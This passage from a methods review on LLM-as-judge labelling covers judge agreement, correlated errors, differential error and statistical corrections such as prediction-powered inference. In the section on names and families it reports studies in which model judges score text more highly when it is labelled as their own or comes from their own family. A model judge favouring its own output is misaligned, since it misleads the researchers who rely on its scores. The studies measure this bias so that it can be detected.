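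Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the answers that three of the eight generators gave to 100 of the 600 questions. Its scores matched GPT-4o's on the direction of all five style effects and seven of the eight guidance effects. The exception was guidance about feedback, where GPT-4o's scores showed a moderate decrease and Claude's showed a small increase that was not statistically significant.

The 13 directions amount to far fewer than 13 independent comparisons, because all the scores describe the same answers and GPT-4o's eight guidance scores all moved the same way. The probability that the judges would match on at least 12 of 13 by chance is therefore higher than the roughly 1 in 585 it would be if each direction were a separate coin flip.

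Each judge came from the same model family as one of the three generators, but this probably mattered little. Won and Hu compared two sets of answers from the same generators, so a judge biased towards its own family would have favoured both sets. On GPT-4o's own answers, the judges still agreed on 12 of the 13 directions.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that both judges simply treated friendly words as a sign of attunement to people's feelings. A word-counting program found more friendly and positive words in the persona answers, but GPT-4o rated those answers as less attuned. If both judges had relied on friendly words, they would have rated the persona answers as more attuned.

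A bias about translated English that both judges share is harder to rule out. Both judges read translations for one method and original English for the other, so a shared tendency to rate translated prose as more formal would affect both sets of labels. Won and Hu repeated their analysis on the questions that had translated best, but that check did not cover the translation of the answers.

*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used other judges to regrade a personalisation benchmark, which tests whether a model can match a face, voice or description to one of several personal profiles and answer a question about that person. The judges graded correctness, so this is only indirect evidence about descriptive labels. GPT-5.6 Sol gave most of the eleven models lower scores than the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did, but ranked them in a similar order. The rank correlation between the two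 judges, which is 1 when the orders are identical, was 0.91. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the main judge, it was 0.89.

These correlations overstate the judges' agreement, because the judges graded only 391 of the 750 items. The other 359 items lacked the right profile, and a program scored them by checking for phrases the model used to decline to answer, so changing the judge could not affect those scores. On the items the judges graded, the rank correlations were only 0.66 and 0.63. A replication should therefore report agreement on the items that the judge grades.

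### Nine judges, about two votes

Judges from different companies may have been trained on much of the same text, and some are trained on one another's output. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) therefore treats agreement between models as useful evidence, but not as implying that the models are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how far judges fall short of independence.

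The judges were nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its label differed from the most common human one. By this standard, the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

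Kohli then calculated the error correlation, phi (φ), for each pair of judges. The average was 0.391, where 1 means that both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. If two judges are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9% of the items. With a φ of 0.39, both are wrong on about 17%, so when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong 57% of the time.

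The effective number of judges follows from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k. If the votes have a correlation of φ, averaging divides it only by

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

so k correlated judges reduce random error as much as n_eff independent ones would. For Kohli's panel, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Smaller panels with a φ of 0.39 lose less, but they still lose a good deal:

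| Judges (k) | Effective number (n_eff) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

A second judge is worth a bit less than half an independent vote, and a third adds only a quarter of one.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on more than 99.9% of the pairs they all agreed on. Over all 1,000 pairs, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

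Item difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, explains little of the 0.39 average correlation between judges' errors. Judges with different habits could still make the same errors if some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, and the average correlation fell to 0.06.

Ambiguity may explain some of the correlation between the judges' errors, since judges that all choose a reasonable but less popular label all count as wrong. But it can't explain most of it, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

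Judges from different families were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same family, with average correlations of about 0.39 and 0.44. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The least correlated pair had a φ of 0.16. By the formula, two judges are worth 1.25 votes at a correlation of 0.60 and 1.72 votes at 0.16, so the choice of pair matters more than whether the judges come from different families.

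Kohli did not test topic, persona or style labels. Inference between sentences is a standard exercise for language models, so the judges may have learned to make similar mistakes on it from similar training examples. The effective number was also about two when the judges compared the quality of chatbot answers, which suggests that the problem is not confined to one task. A researcher who labels topics should take 0.39 as a warning that their own judges may also be correlated, but not as an estimate of that correlation.

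n_eff also can't show whether two judges' errors bias a comparison between generators in the same direction, because it only measures whether the errors fall on the same texts. Suppose two generators, A and B, write 1,000 texts each, and neither ever sounds like a teacher. Each judge wrongly labels 10% of A's texts as teaching, independently of the other judge, and makes no mistakes on B's. Over all 2,000 texts, φ is only 0.05, so the two judges count as 1.9 independent votes. Yet both judges' labels show the same false gap of ten percentage points between A and B.

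### Whether mixed panels help

Before these results, in 2024, Verga and colleagues reported that panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli argues that the findings are compatible, because the earlier study compared panels with an average judge, not with the best one. A panel reduces the effect of its weaker members' quirks, so it can do better than most of its members but worse than the strongest.

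A researcher without reference labels can't tell which judge is best, so using a panel of three may be safer than choosing one blindly. This is a reasonable defence of panels on grounds of accuracy, but it doesn't justify counting three matching labels as three independent pieces of evidence.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, looked for more independent combinations of judges. They made ten judges by giving each of five small open models two prompts, and had them decide which of two answers was better. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

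Stronger models were more accurate, but their errors were also more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of the pairs in one test set. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provide as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. If two judges with this correlation are each wrong on 8% of items, the second repeats about 60% of the first one's errors.

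Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap in their errors. The strong models' errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open models. Adding five open judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But this mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while a panel of only the three strong judges from different companies was right on 93.3%. The mixed panel did better on a set of pairs about safety, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

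A weaker judge can be useful for replication even if nobody would choose it as the main judge. It is most useful when it confirms a finding. When it doesn't, the researcher has to read some of the texts to work out whether the first judge was biased or the second wasn't good enough.

Changing how the votes count does not solve the problem. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and estimating their error rates from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. *EigenBench* (2025) lets the panel set its own weights. Models judge one another's behaviour against a written constitution, and the judgments of those that score well get more weight in the next round of averaging. If most of the panel shares a habit, such a scheme could give more weight to the judges that have it.

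Correlated judges also affect significance tests. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers, with ten votes per pair, and tested whether the judges favoured the better answers. The result was significant in 79% of the draws with the 1,000 votes treated as separate observations, and in 52% with each pair treated as one observation. In 28% of the draws, the result was significant only when every vote was counted separately, though for pairs about mathematics this happened at most 2% of the time. When two judges label the same 1,000 texts, the sample size is therefore 1,000, not 2,000.

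### Names, families and characters

The most direct test of whether judges share habits is to change only the stated source of a text, as Haverals and Martin did, because any difference in the scores must then come from the judge.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in 90 model-written texts from 0 to 10. Popov varied the filename, which was either neutral or suggested that a person or a particular model had written the text. All three judges gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename suggested a model than when it suggested a person. The effect is small, but it replicated across judges from three companies even though it comes from the filenames and not the texts.

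The habit was less uniform in an earlier experiment with four texts that Popov had written. Compared with a neutral name or Popov's first name, a model's name lowered the scores from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon but raised those from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some effects on single texts were much larger than the averages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, and another text 0.56 points lower. A check that finds little bias on average can therefore miss bias that depends on the text.

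Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the model names. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The same models then scored sets that were described to them as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Every judge gave higher scores to sets described as its own, regardless of which model had chosen them, and the average difference was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

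This bias affects replication differently from the one Popov found. If the labels are true, each judge favours a different generator, so a second judge from another family may expose the bias. A general bias against text by language models would affect all the judges in the same way, so a second judge would reproduce it.

The evidence is less clear on whether a judge favours its own family when it doesn't know the source. Popov used neutral filenames and adjusted for each judge's strictness and each generator's writing quality. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's 0.55 higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's 0.28 lower. In a blind test, Chae and colleagues found no preference for a judge's own choices after adjusting for quality and strictness and excluding two judges that placed more than four fifths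 of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

The results may differ because Popov's judges read whole texts in the generator's own prose, while the judges in the other study saw only lists of ready-made sentences. If judges favour a familiar style, only Popov's experiment could have detected it. The effect might also extend beyond a single model family. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes research in which judges favoured models that made errors similar to their own.

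The character that a company trains into a judge can also affect its judgements. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models with different trained characters score the same stories, and their scores differed. The judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. But a difference in how high judges score overall is enough to cause problems for persona labels, because a cheerful judge and a severe one may set different thresholds for "rude". Two judges from different companies may also agree partly because both companies train their models to be polite assistants.

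Most of this evidence concerns scores for quality. A judge's bias against a text should have little effect on its topic label, because a bad proof is still about mathematics. Bias can affect persona labels more, because the same reply could count as "confident" or "arrogant", or as "patient" or "condescending". A preference for one source could therefore change the label without the judge making a factual error.

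### A procedure for replication

The following steps address these problems in the order in which a researcher would meet them:

1. Choose a second judge from a family that wrote none of the texts, and preferably one whose errors differ from those of the first judge. Accuracy still matters, since a judge that cannot recognise the attribute can neither confirm nor refute anything.
2. Remove the generators' names from prompts, filenames and text identifiers. The second judge should not see the first judge's labels either.
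3. Write down the claim and the criterion for success before relabelling.
4. Draw the texts at random within each generator, and take enough of them for the second judge to detect the difference.
5. Report the result for each generator and label separately, as well as the overall agreement.
6. Have people read a sample of the disagreements and a smaller sample of the agreements, without knowing which model wrote each text.

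If every model family suitable for judging also generated some of the texts, a comparison of two families can use one judge from each. When both judges favour their own family, their biases are opposed, so a finding that holds with both is more convincing than one from two judges with the same connection to the texts. This doesn't help if one judge is biased against its own family, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 was, because both judges may then favour the same family.

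Measuring whether two judges' errors differ requires reference labels, because the judges can agree when both are right or when both are wrong. Kohli found that the estimate of n_eff settled after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong on around a third of them. If each judge is wrong on only 5% of the texts, 200 texts contain about ten errors per judge, and one or two errors that coincide by chance would change φ considerably.

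The criterion for success should match the claim. For "A writes about religion more than B", a researcher might require that the second judge's 95% interval for the difference lie above zero. For "A writes about religion twice as often", the second judge's labels must also give a similar ratio. Researchers who test many attributes also need to state in advance how many must replicate, because readers can't otherwise tell whether seven out of eight is a success or a partial failure.

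Small samples can make a real difference look like a failed replication. For example, Kwon and Zou reported religion in 4.6% of texts for one family and 2.6% for another. If the second judge's underlying rates are the same, a test needs about 1,360 texts from each family for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 200 texts from each, the chance is about 19%, so a non-significant result would be very weak evidence against the difference.

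Disagreements are most informative when the researcher sorts them by generator and by pair of labels. Suppose judge 1 says "teacher" and judge 2 says "friend" for 200 of generator A's texts but for only 20 of B's. The finding then depends on those 220 texts, and reading 30 or 40 of them may show a numbered list in nearly every one. In other disagreements neither judge is clearly right, because people disagree about the texts too, as Nakamura and colleagues often found. The remedy for these is a clearer codebook or a second permitted label.

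It is useful to read some of the texts the judges agree on, because when both give the same wrong label, the error never appears among their disagreements. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9% of the items they labelled unanimously. At that rate, a random sample of 30 agreed texts has a 94% chance of including at least one shared error. One error isn't enough to estimate the rate reliably, but it can show what kind of mistake to look for in a larger sample.

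### What two agreeing judges cannot rule out

Two judges normally receive the same codebook, so agreement between them can't show that the codebook is sound. If the codebook counts every multiple-choice question as education, both judges will understate the share of biology. They can agree on every label even when the labels don't capture what the researcher meant by topic.

The length of the codebook may also affect all judges in the same way. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked models whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, presenting the rule first alone and then as part of a longer set. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that a reply about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule against regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked the same reply against the full set. Every model tested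 became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew, and when its two judgements differed, the one made with the longer set was nearly always more lenient.

A prompt that asks about twenty persona traits at once may therefore find each trait less often than twenty separate prompts would. This extrapolates from rules to traits, but it is easy to test by asking about one trait at a time on a few hundred texts. A second judge with the same long prompt would not reveal the problem.

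Replication with a second judge also can't show whether the choice of texts skewed the result. If the researcher's opening phrases happen to lead one generator to write sermons, both judges will correctly label the sermons as religion. The finding is then true of those texts but may not hold for what the generator usually writes. Testing that requires new texts produced with different openings.

Finally, both judges may rely on the same surface feature. If a researcher suspects a particular feature, changing the texts is a better test than adding a third judge. In the example of the numbered lists, a program could turn each list into ordinary paragraphs without changing the wording, and both judges could label the new versions. If A's lead in "teaching" disappears for both, they were responding to the layout. If it remains, that explanation is wrong, though both judges may still rely on another,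 untested surface feature.

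## How labelling errors distort comparisons, and how to correct them

A weakness that two judges share can make generators appear to differ when they do not. The size of this false difference depends on two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of texts with an attribute that the judge correctly labels as having it. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of texts without the attribute that the judge wrongly labels as having it.

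Suppose a share p of a generator's texts are religious. The judge correctly labels p × TPR of all the texts "religion" and adds another (1 − p) × FPR by mistake, so the share it reports is

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, two generators would come out like this:

| True share | Correct "religion" labels | Wrong "religion" labels | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
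| 5% | 4.50% | 4.75% | 9.25% |
| 10% | 9.00% | 4.50% | 13.50% |

The judge labels about 95% of the 5% generator's texts correctly, but more than half of its "religion" labels for them are wrong, because there are so many non-religious texts that even a low FPR produces a lot of mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge overstates any share below FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates any share above it. Here that threshold is one third, and most topics have a smaller share, so this judge would overstate them.

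The true difference of five points shrinks to 4.25, and the 10% generator seems to write about religion only 1.5 times as often as the other, instead of twice as often. When the judge has the same error rates on both generators, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR (known as Youden's J), which is 0.85 here. Equal error rates can therefore hide a real difference, but they cannot create one, or reverse one unless the TPR is below the FPR.

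J is also a better guide than accuracy for choosing a judge. If 5% of texts are religious, a judge that never uses the label "religion" has a J of 0 but is 95% accurate, slightly more than the judge in the table. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by their balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1) ÷ 2. The judge that never uses the label scores 50% on this measure, and the judge in the table scores 92.5%.

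### When the error rates differ between generators

*Differential error* means that a judge's error rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose 5% of the texts from each of two generators are religious, and the judge's TPR is 0.90 for both, but its FPR is 0.05 for generator A and 0.10 for generator B. The judge would label 9.25% of A's texts and 14% of B's as religious, and its errors would account for the whole difference of 4.75 points. If 8% of A's texts were religious, the judge would label 11.8% of A's texts as religious, which is still below B's 14% even though A writes about religion more often.

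The false positive rate (FPR) can differ between two generators, A and B, even if the judge treats their texts the same way. Suppose the judge mistakes 20% of philosophy texts for religion, but only 1% of other non-religious texts. If philosophy makes up 5% of A's non-religious texts and 30% of B's, the FPR is about 2% for A and 6.7% for B. Removing the generators' names from the prompt would not help, because the difference comes from the texts' topics.

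A second judge that also confuses philosophy with religion would report much the same false gap. A human check that mixed texts from both generators would not reveal the problem either, because it would measure only the average false positive rate, about 7.5%. Researchers need to estimate error rates for each generator separately.

Each wrong label changes a generator's reported share by at most one text, so if a judge mislabels 3% of each generator's texts, the difference between two generators' shares can be off by up to six percentage points. GPT-OSS's 29-point lead over Qwen in mathematics and programming could therefore be entirely false only if the percentages of mislabelled texts in the two families added up to at least 29%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove the equivalent result for rankings of model performance in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

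### How often labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion. It used 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies, such as labelling topic, political ideology or humour. Eighteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

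The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One was whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, they ran the same significance test on the human labels and on the model labels, and treated the human result as correct. GPT-4o's labels led to these errors:

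| Result with human labels | Result with GPT-4o's labels | How often |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Significant difference | 26.3% |
| Significant difference | No significant difference | 31.7% |
| Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% |

The error rate was therefore 26.3% when there was no difference to find and 36.0% when there was one. Baumann and colleagues average the two to get the 31% they report for the strongest models. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% that random labels would produce. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

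Accurate labels did not always prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model had an F1 score of 0.93 (F1 counts both missed and false labels, and 1 means there are none), yet half the conclusions were wrong. For several tasks and models, the errors did more harm than the same amount of random error would have. Errors concentrated in one group, known as differential error, would explain this because they can create differences between groups, while random errors mostly shrink them.

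Detailed prompts did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions, but rewording a prompt may still change the conclusion. When Baumann and colleagues analysed which factors predicted wrong conclusions, the type of prompt and its level of detail made up less than 1% of the explained variation, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for F1. However, all the factors together explained only 15% of the variation, and any effect of a prompt on accuracy was probably counted under F1. By choosing among the models and prompts tested, a researcher could have produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none.

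Human labels gave better protection against false differences. When the researchers used only human labels, on 100 randomly chosen texts, the rate of false differences fell to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when they combined human labels with uncorrected model labels. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%.

This protection exists partly because small samples rarely show a significant difference. If 5% of one generator's texts and 10% of another's are religious, a test with 50 human-labelled texts from each would find a significant difference only about 15% of the time. With a hundred labels, a researcher can avoid announcing a false difference, but would miss most real differences in how often rare topics appear.

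The 31% comes mostly from texts written by people, such as tweets, news articles and party manifestos, grouped by keywords or by facts such as the author's sex. It therefore doesn't estimate how often comparisons between generators go wrong. Generators often differ in layout and stock phrases across all their texts, which gives a judge more opportunities for differential error. But GPT-4o and the other models tested are far weaker than current judges, so today's labels should contain fewer errors.

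Because conclusions are judged by significance tests, a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with model labels counts as a wrong conclusion, even if the estimated difference has hardly changed. The rate of false differences rose to nearly 70% when the result with human labels was close to the 0.05 threshold. Some of the 31% therefore comes from borderline cases that a careful researcher would not have treated as firm findings.

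Comparisons between generators usually involve far more texts than these tasks did, so they are less likely to miss real differences and more likely to find false ones. Kwon and Zou had 16,000 texts per model. If 5% of each generator's texts were truly religious, an FPR of 5% for one generator and 6% for the other would produce a significant difference about 80% of the time at that sample size. A small p-value is therefore no evidence against differential error.

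### Inverting the formula

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula for q to recover the true share:

p = (q − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Lee and colleagues trace this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. It gives (9.25% − 5%) ÷ 0.85 = 5% for generator A and (14% − 10%) ÷ 0.80 = 5% for generator B, so the false difference disappears.

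This correction works only with the right error rates for each generator. If the researcher used the average FPR of 7.5% for both, the corrected shares would be 2.1% for A and 7.9% for B. The false gap would grow from 4.75 points to 5.8, because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any remaining error.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Judges marked exam answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, as correct or incorrect. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

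| Method | Gemma 3's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates avoided the false conclusion but left an interval too wide to be useful, because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5. Most judges should recognise a religious text far more reliably, so the errors in topic studies are likely to be smaller.

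The mathematics results are more worrying because there was less warning. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (interval 3.0 to 15.6). Finding no significant difference in error rates is not enough to justify using the same rates for both generators.

An interval for the corrected share has to include the uncertainty in the error rates, which researchers estimate from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance as

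[q(1 − q) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of texts labelled by the judge, m₀ is the number of human-labelled texts without the attribute, and m₁ is the number with it. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side. Lee and colleagues also make a small adjustment that improves the interval when there are few human labels.

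For generator A, suppose the judge has labelled 10,000 texts, and people have labelled 150 religious and 150 non-religious ones. The estimated share of religious texts is 5%, plus or minus 0.7 points if we treat the error rates as exactly known, or 4.0 points if we include their uncertainty. Nearly all of the increase comes from the false positive rate, because it applies to the 95% of texts that are non-religious.

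A better division of the same 300 human labels helps. The rule that Lee and colleagues derive would use about seven non-religious texts for every religious one, which reduces the margin to 3.1 points. (Nobody knows which texts are religious before people read them, so in practice this means sampling by the judge's label and weighting the results.)

However, 300 randomly chosen texts labelled by people would give a margin of about 2.5 points without the judge. By Lee and colleagues' condition for large samples, human labels alone are the better choice with this judge's error rates whenever the true share is below about 8%. They tested seven judges on which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and human labels alone gave the more precise estimate for all seven. The formula is therefore most useful for common attributes and accurate judges.

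It also becomes unwieldy for a long list of labels. With 24 topics, the researcher needs 552 error rates, one for how often the judge mistakes each topic for each of the other 23. Treating one topic at a time as a yes-or-no label requires only two rates per topic, but the FPR then depends on what else the generator writes about, as in the philosophy example.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

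*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that doesn't require separate error rates. People label a random sample of the texts. The researcher takes the share of the sample that the judge gave a particular label and subtracts the share that people gave it. The researcher then subtracts this difference from the judge's share in the full set.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 texts by generator B and reports that 14% are religious. People then label 400 of them:

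| | People: religion | People: not religion |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: religion | 18 | 34 |
| Judge: not religion | 2 | 346 |

In the sample, the judge's share is 52 ÷ 400 = 13% and the human labellers' share is 20 ÷ 400 = 5%, so the judge's share is eight percentage points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's 14% share for the full set gives a corrected estimate of 6%.

When the judge is inaccurate, this estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a number, λ, that controls how much weight the judge gets:

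estimate = people's share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the full set − judge's share in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the people's. In this example it is about 0.3, which gives 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 5.3%. The same data give these results with each method:

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
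|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | 14.0% | ±0.7 points |
| People's labels alone | 5.0% | ±2.1 points |
| Inverted formula | 6.2% | ±3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.0% | ±2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ | 5.3% | ±1.8 points |

If 5% of the generator's texts are religious, the judge's labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is the only one that excludes the true rate. The version with λ improves only slightly on the human labels because this judge makes so many false positives.

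In Fiedler's biology comparison, the version with λ put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7. The direction was right, but the estimate was about three times the true lead, which still fell outside the interval. A correction cannot fully fix a comparison when the judge is this poor.

Prediction-powered inference also depends more than the inverted formula does on how researchers choose the human-labelled texts. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the attribute is more common in the human-labelled set than in the texts under study. The inverted formula remains valid as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. A researcher who reuses human labels from an earlier project, where half the texts were religious, could therefore use the inverted formula but not prediction-powered inference, provided the earlier texts resemble the new generator's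 closely enough for the judge's error rates to be the same.

### Correcting each text

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) describe in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replaces each text's label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R ÷ π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, Y is the human label, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for people to read. R is 1 if people read the text and 0 if they did not, so an unread text keeps its predicted label.

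In the example with 400 human-labelled texts out of 10,000, π is 0.04, so each text that people read stands for 25. Suppose g is the judge's label, 1 for religion and 0 for anything else. Among the 400, a text the judge wrongly labelled religion gets the value 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24, and a religious text the judge missed gets 0 + 25 × (1 − 0) = 25. These values make no sense for individual texts, but their average is right. The judge's 1,400 "religion" labels, minus 34 × 25 for the false ones and plus 2 × 25 for the missed ones, add up to 600. Dividing by 10,000 gives 6%, the same as prediction-powered inference.

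This method is flexible. The probability π can differ between texts, so people can read more of the texts that the judge labelled religion. The prediction g can come from a model that uses the generator and the text's length as well as the judge's label. Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression, for example to compare generators while holding the prompt constant.

The method requires that π is known and above zero for every text. A study in which people read only the texts labelled "religion" breaks this requirement. If the requirement is met, the estimates are valid in large samples however biased the judge is. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, using labels that were 90% accurate without correction produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

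### When the error rates are only bounded

Researchers with too few human labels to estimate the error rates well can sometimes still put rough bounds on them. In the sample of 400, the judge correctly labelled 18 of 20 religious texts and wrongly labelled 34 of the 380 others as religious. The 75% intervals are about 78% to 94% for the TPR and 7.5% to 11% for the FPR. If both rates are within these bounds and the judge labels 14% of texts as religious, the inverted formula gives a true share between about 4% and 9%.

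*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds to produce a single estimate. Its method finds the true share, TPR and FPR that make the observed human and judge labels most probable, considering only error rates inside the bounds. This prevents a few unusual human labels from pushing the estimate towards implausible error rates.

Wrong bounds bias the result, and labelling more texts with the judge does not remove the bias. For a rare attribute, the bound on the FPR matters most. When the true share is 5%, a one-point error in the assumed FPR shifts the estimate about 19 times as much as a one-point error in the assumed TPR. Bounds taken from one generator may be wrong for another, so a comparison needs separate bounds for each generator.

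The method had a modest benefit when Shen and colleagues tested it on labels for toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that did not use bounds, which makes the typical error up to about 5% smaller. A version that set separate bounds for texts with higher and lower judge confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. Both versions helped most when there were few human labels.

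### Missed differences and the limit on savings

Corrections reduce false differences but miss more real ones. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels for each of two generators. The next table shows roughly how often three methods would report a difference in two cases. In the first case, the difference is real, with true shares of 5% and 10%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 for both generators. The second case is the earlier example of a false difference, where both true shares are 5% but the judge's FPR is 0.05 for one generator and 0.10 for the other.

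| Method | Finds the real difference | Reports the false difference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels alone | nearly always | nearly always |
| People's labels alone | 27% | 5% |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ | 48% | 5% |

With 400 human labels per generator, the chance of finding the real difference rises to about 77% using the human labels alone and 96% using the correction.

Baumann and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they tried design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference. Both corrections reduced the rate of false differences, and confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But compared with combining human and model labels without correction, they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

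In their tests, human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any of the corrections. In theory, with enough human labels, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as those labels alone. The judges in these tests may have been too weak to add much, and estimating the correction from a small sample adds error. A researcher with only a few hundred human labels should therefore report the estimate from those labels alone next to the corrected one.

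Better statistics can't remove this trade-off. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased correction based on a random sample can make human labels worth more than 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The limit holds however many texts the judge labels. For several combinations of error rates, it works out as follows:

| True share | TPR | FPR | Most that 400 human labels can be worth |
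|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.10 | about 540 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.05 | about 680 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.01 | about 1,800 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.05 | about 1,450 |

They also proved that the gain is at most a factor of two when the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it evaluates. They meant this result for quality scores, where the condition covers new models that are better than their judges. In their experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, the factor reached two only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

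The same mathematics applies to descriptive labels, with the share of the more common answer replacing the model's score. If 5% of texts are religious, a judge with an accuracy of 95% or less can at most double the value of the human labels. Always answering "not religion" would also be 95% accurate, so this is a low standard for a rare topic, but a judge can still fail to meet it.

The limit does not apply to constrained estimation, which accepts some bias, and choosing the texts for human labelling strategically rather than at random may improve on it somewhat. But the table suggests that reducing the judge's false positives helps more with a rare label than refining the correction. Cutting the FPR from 5% to 1% and raising the TPR to 95% would make 400 human labels worth up to 1,800 instead of 680. A clearer codebook rule for separating philosophy from religion might achieve part of that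 improvement in the judge's error rates.
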